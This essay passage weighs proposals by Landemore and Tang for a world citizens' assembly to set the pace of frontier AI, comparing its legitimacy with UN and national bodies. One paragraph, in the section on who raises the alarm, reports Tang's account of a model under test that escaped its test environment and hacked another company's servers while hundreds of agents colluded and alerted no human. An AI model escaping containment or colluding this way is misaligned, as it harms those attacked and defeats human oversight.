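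Rivals do not always need a neutral witness, either. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other's sites. AI is different because an American inspector inside a Chinese laboratory might learn how to build the model. That is a good reason to want neutral inspectors, but they would have to understand what they were inspecting.

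### What the assembly would decide

The assembly would represent everyone alive. This check compares it with the present arrangement, in which a few companies and two governments set the pace of AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives a reason to want an alternative. He asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A general slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, however sincere Amodei is.

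An assembly would need to define "pace" before voting on it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, the assembly would have to choose a capability level, a date or condition, and a territory, which a simple vote for "slower AI" would leave undecided. Two days before the joint proposal, Tang (2026) said in an interview that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power should move to them from systems nobody understands (*2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*). Someone would have to decide which systems belong in each category.

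The assembly's power is the most important term, and "witness" and "set the pace" imply different powers. A witness reports what others do and mainly needs knowledge and trust, while a body that sets the pace gives instructions and so also needs a right to be obeyed.

### Landemore's three stages

A month earlier, Landemore had published a plan that reaches a world assembly last:

1. *Consultation through chatbots.* AI companies ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and never do. Within months, models turn the answers into a short interim draft, with regional differences shown separately.
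2. *Online deliberation.* People from around the world discuss the draft with one another in real time, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the reasons that the models gave.
3. *Assemblies.* Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A world assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier texts.

Landemore would have preferred to begin with assemblies, but she fears there may not be time. She says that if time runs out early, the world will at least have a draft. That is true, but the draft would come from the stage that she concedes has "limited legitimacy". The faster AI advances, the more the outcome depends on this weakest stage. The model-written draft could also shape the second stage, because people would start by editing it.

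The final text would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which campaigners and governments cite although no court enforces it. The comparison gives the proposal less support than it appears to, because governments authorised the declaration by adopting it at the UN in 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions, and a consultation has no such authorisation. The two main treaties that turned the declaration into binding law took effect only in 1976, and a 28-year delay is long for people worried about what AI will do by the end of this decade.

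Landemore adds that countries refusing to take part would face penalties, such as losing access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. But the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so other countries could not easily punish it by withholding chips, although it could punish them.

The August plan also differs from the September proposal on independence. In August, Landemore wanted AI companies to run the first stage and the UN to convene the last. She also wrote that assemblies need official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, which only public authorities can provide. An assembly independent of governments gives up some of these, unless "independent" means something narrower than having no link to governments.

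### Did early constitutions start out this badly?

Landemore defends the first stage by comparing it to early democratic constitutions. Most of them excluded women, she writes, but later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion rather than voiding them.

The analogy shows that an institution with a flawed beginning can become legitimate later, but not that it was legitimate at the time for the people it excluded. An American woman in 1800 had little reason to think she had consented to the constitution just because her great-granddaughters would vote. If the constitution is legitimate today, that is largely because of the later corrections. Similarly, a chatbot consultation on AI could earn authority once the later stages had happened, but the prospect of those stages would not give it authority beforehand.

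Correction was also slow and sometimes violent. The United States ended slavery only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Switzerland adopted its federal constitution in 1848, but women did not gain the national vote until 1971, through a referendum open only to men. Excluded people had to wait for those who already had political rights to include them. People without internet access would likewise depend on companies and organisers to reach the third stage.

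American voters also elected the conventions that ratified their constitution, and the document contained a procedure for amending it. A consultation has no such conventions or procedure. In Landemore's favour, her draft would bind nobody, so it would affect the people it left out far less than a constitution that governed them. The analogy is therefore acceptable as a defence of starting with advice, but it fails for a decision that nobody can correct later, such as permission to build a system that escapes human control.

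### The six questions

The table compares the September proposal with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and with a democracy's legislature. The comparison uses the proposal's defining features: it is a citizens' assembly, drawn to reflect humanity, that neither companies nor governments control.

| Question | World assembly | UN Global Dialogue | National legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | **Weak.** Independent founders can choose a lottery but cannot grant public power | **Partial.** A UN resolution created it, but many of the governments behind it are unelected | **Good.** Voters elect it under a constitution |
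| Who is in the room? | **Good.** A lottery can approach the world's mix of sex, age and country | **Partial.** Delegations from 163 countries came, but they were officials | **Weak.** Foreigners cannot sit, and politicians rarely resemble voters |
| Whose views reach the text? | **Partial.** Members vote, but organisers and experts frame the choices | **Weak.** Two ambassadors write the summary, and no state votes on it | **Partial.** Drafts and votes are public, but lobbyists have influence |
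| Who can demand reasons? | **Weak.** No company or government has authority over it | **Partial.** Governments can question the chairs, but individuals cannot | **Good.** Voters, opponents and the press question members constantly |
| Who can sanction or remove? | **Weak.** Members go home, and outsiders cannot dismiss them | **Partial.** Governments can recall delegates or end the meetings | **Good.** Voters can remove members at elections |
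| What can an injured person do? | **Weak.** She could sue the organisers, but advice is rarely unlawful | **Weak.** The UN is immune from suits | **Good.** Courts can review what officials do under its laws, and in many countries the laws too |

The legislature does much better than the assembly, but only for its own citizens. For a translator in Manila who loses work to an American model, most of the "good" entries in the last column become "weak", and the assembly at least offers a small chance of a seat.

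Public support for slowing AI does not authorise the assembly, because people can agree with what it might recommend without authorising it. Supporters could cite five national polls from 2026 in which, Hendrix reports, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites 63% support for a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. But all the respondents lived in the United States. The chief executives' agreement doesn't authorise the assembly either.

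The assembly's greatest strength is its representative membership, but that could also make it less trusted as a witness. In a group of 100 that matched the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. American officials who fear Chinese influence may not trust such a group, especially if its Chinese members cannot safely contradict their own government. The Chinese government may have similar doubts about organisers based in Europe or America. Giving the two countries 11 seats each would look fairer to their governments but would make the assembly less representative of the world's population.

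Members would depend heavily on others to tell them what is happening inside the companies. Most people who know either work there or are evaluators the companies let in. Landemore and Tang see this weakness in the pledges of September 2026, and write that evaluators cannot reassure a rival when the companies engage them and define the limits they judge by. An assembly could fix both problems by choosing the evaluators and setting the limits itself, but it would then need its own experts to explain the choices.

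Taiwan offers an encouraging example of how members' views can shape a text. In 2024 the government sent messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to ask about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-made fakes of well-known people. According to Tang, 447 people who together matched the population's profile then met online in groups of ten, and an idea advanced only if its proposer persuaded the other nine. A language model combined the proposals from the 44 groups. Tang reports that 85% of the members agreed with the package and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties then backed it in parliament, and within a year advertisements impersonating people had fallen by 94%.

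Tang was an organiser and is not a neutral judge of the results. The sequence is still impressive, but a government took part at every step. A ministry convened the meeting and legislators made the changes. The case is evidence for assemblies whose answer a government is waiting for, and these are close to the opposite of independent.

Landemore has already supplied the standard for the last three questions. Landemore and Tasioulas write that "Accountability is key to legitimacy", and they criticised OpenAI's board for lacking accountability. By that standard, an assembly that no company or government controls must be accountable to somebody else.

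The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* makes a related criticism. It argues that research on AI and democracy gives too much attention to lotteries and deliberation, and too little to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Such publics include parties, unions and campaign groups, which can remember a broken promise and punish it at the next election. The 1,300 employees who asked for a slowdown could do something similar, since their employers can't easily replace them. An assembly might give such groups a text to rally behind, but it can't punish broken promises itself once its members go home.

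### Who sets limits and who raises the alarm

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates the tasks that suit an assembly from those that don't. Xiyue argues that assemblies are exceptionally good at working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it. That job doesn't normally require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident, so their slowness becomes an advantage.

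*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that a panel chosen by lot can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technology. A standing panel could certainly meet sooner than a new one, but its members' dependence on experts is a bigger obstacle than the speed of meeting. Tang recounts that in the summer of 2026, a model under test at OpenAI got out of its test environment and hacked another AI company's servers, while hundreds of agents colluded and none tried to alert a human. Finding out how that happened takes engineers with access to logs. A hundred people on a video call, many of them working through interpreters, would have had to rely on the engineers' judgment.

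A sensible division would run in three steps:

- *Before:* the assembly decides which dangers are unacceptable and how much proof of safety a company owes the public.
- *During:* inspectors test the models against those limits, and officials with legal powers stop a dangerous one.
- *Afterwards:* the assembly reviews whether the company and the officials behaved as they should have, for example whether they told the victims promptly.

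This division weakens the proposal's main argument, because checking whether a company is keeping to its pace is mostly technical work, for which the assembly would be poorly suited. The assembly could still take the definition of acceptable risk away from the companies that profit from it, which Landemore and Tang have good reason to want.

### Starting locally

Some people, including Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz, would put more weight on local assemblies, which organisers know how to run. Verhulst and Mona Sloane coined the term "AI localism" for rules that cities and regions make about AI, and Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports that governments and other bodies have held over 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar panels worldwide, but also that they are expensive, slow and hard to scale.

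Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked residents how its departments should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected people met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. Brussels planned a similar assembly for autumn 2026. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) reports that about 65 residents were to advise the regional government on responsible digital technology.

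In both places the authority that asked the question can act on the answer, and residents who dislike the result can vote against the politicians responsible. Local assemblies therefore do better than a world assembly on the last three questions. They also deal with matters people know first-hand, such as whether software should sort applications for housing. But Snohomish County can decide only what its own staff use, not when OpenAI trains its next model, so local assemblies are a poor substitute for a world assembly on the pace of AI.

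The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose white paper appeared in July 2026, tries to connect the two levels. It calls for community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. After the UN's first Global Dialogue, the campaign published recommendations for giving citizens a place at the next one. Tang described a similar structure in a conversation with OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang said that worldwide deliberation would need "multiple zooming levels", of which random assemblies were only one part.

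Attaching assemblies to the UN would give them an existing body to report to, which the 2021 Global Assembly lacked. But that body, the Global Dialogue, has little power because it only informs governments. A recommendation from a village in Kenya would have to make it into a world summary and then a diplomatic summary before any minister read it. Communities with an active charity and some money would also hold assemblies first, so even 500 local meetings would not be a representative sample of humanity. The track is a good way to collect experiences that diplomats overlook, but its results would be poor evidence of what the world wants.

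### From advice to a veto

Suppose first that the world assembly only advises governments. Its weak authorisation does little harm, because governments may ignore the advice and remain responsible for what they do. A company that loses money because a government followed the advice can challenge that government. People still need a better way to demand reasons from the assembly, since advice is worth little if nobody can ask how the members reached it. It would be enough for the assembly to publish its evidence, drafts and votes, and to send a few members to answer questions from parliaments.

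Chance matters much more if the assembly can veto any training run above an agreed capability level. Suppose that 45% of humanity wants to block each of ten training runs, and that a new random group of 100 people votes on each. If a simple majority were enough for a veto, the group would wrongly block any given run about 13% of the time, and the chance of at least one mistaken veto in ten would be 76%. Requiring 60 votes reduces that chance to about 2% but makes the opposite mistake common. If 55% of humanity wanted to block a run, a group that needed 60 votes would let it through about four times in five. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which error is more likely, and people disagree about which error is worse for frontier AI.

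If the assembly had a veto, the answers on authorisation, removal and remedy would no longer be good enough, even with the perfect random sample that those numbers assume. A veto moves a decision from people whom voters can dismiss to people whom nobody can dismiss. It also harms some people who never agreed to the arrangement. For example, a hospital may be waiting for the blocked model, and a patient may die for lack of it. A veto would leave them with nobody to lobby, whereas if the assembly only gave advice, they could lobby the government that makes the final decision.

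AI companies could grant the assembly a veto by contract, as Meta did when it promised to obey its Oversight Board on individual posts. The veto would bind the companies that signed, but it would not give the assembly public authority, and a company that had not signed could race ahead.

### Repairs

The easiest improvement is to add a duty to reply. Governments that support the assembly could promise in advance to answer each recommendation within, say, 90 days, and to give reasons for any refusal. AI companies could make the same promise. Members could then hold governments and companies to a specific commitment, as the French convention's members could with President Macron. The assembly would need no stronger authorisation than it needs to give advice, because a duty to reply doesn't let it command anyone.

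A larger change would be to make the assembly independent in the way courts are. Governments create courts by law, pay for them and enforce their judgments, but ministers cannot dictate verdicts or dismiss judges who displease them. A group of democracies could found a world assembly on the same terms, by a treaty that their parliaments approve. The treaty would fix the budget for several years and have members chosen by lottery. The assembly's authority would then be traceable to elected parliaments, and no minister or chief executive would control its conclusions. The founding parliaments could remove members for taking bribes but not for how they voted, and the assembly's mandate would lapse after two or three years unless they renewed it.

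Court review would help injured people most. The assembly's decisions should take effect through national orders, which judges can suspend or cancel. A company could challenge the evidence, and so could the hospital if the law gave it standing. The treaty would also have to let foreigners bring cases in those courts, or the translator in Manila would be no better off than she is now.

A referendum would help most with authorisation, and it would answer Lafont's objection about blind deference. Each founding country could let its citizens vote on the assembly's powers, and later on the assembly's main limits on risk. Referendums are too slow and blunt for decisions about individual models, but they suit broad questions, such as whether anyone should build a system that its makers cannot reliably shut down.

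Even with all these repairs, a permanent veto would be hard to justify in countries that had not joined, but a power to delay would be easier to justify. Britain's unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently. A world assembly could have a similar right to pause a training run for 60 days while elected governments decided what to do. If they did nothing, the run would go ahead, and voters would know that their governments were responsible.

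Without the United States and China, the founders could not stop a training run in either country. They could keep a model out of their own markets, as the European Union's AI Act already allows, and a bloc with enough customers would have some influence on a company's plans. An assembly with that backing would give rivals a published limit, but it would need technical inspectors to find out who had exceeded it.
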